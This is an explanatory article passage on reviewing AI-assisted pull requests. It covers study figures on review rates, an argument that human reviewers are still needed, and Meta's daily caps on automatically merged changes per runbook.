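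Open-source AI research projects provide some evidence that the volume of changes is a problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, a share that has stayed level since early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the data by contributor removed the gap. For contributors who submitted unusually many changes, the rate was below 30%, whether or not their code showed signs of AI. Many of them probably use AI, and they may work on projects where nobody else is available to review. Still, limiting how many changes each contributor can submit would address this more directly than a special rule for AI-written code.

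Danjou thinks code review still needs people, because AI reviewers can check whether code does what it is supposed to do but not whether the team should be building it. For example, an update may pass every test but belong to a feature the team plans to drop next month. A limit on submissions forces somebody to ask whether a change is worth making before it reaches review, while automatic merging makes that question easy to skip.

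Meta limits how many changes each runbook can merge automatically per day, from 10 up to 2,000 for those with an established safety record. The limits also contain the damage from a wrong risk label. A runbook with a hidden fault could merge at most 10 bad changes a day at the lowest limit, but up to 2,000 at the highest.
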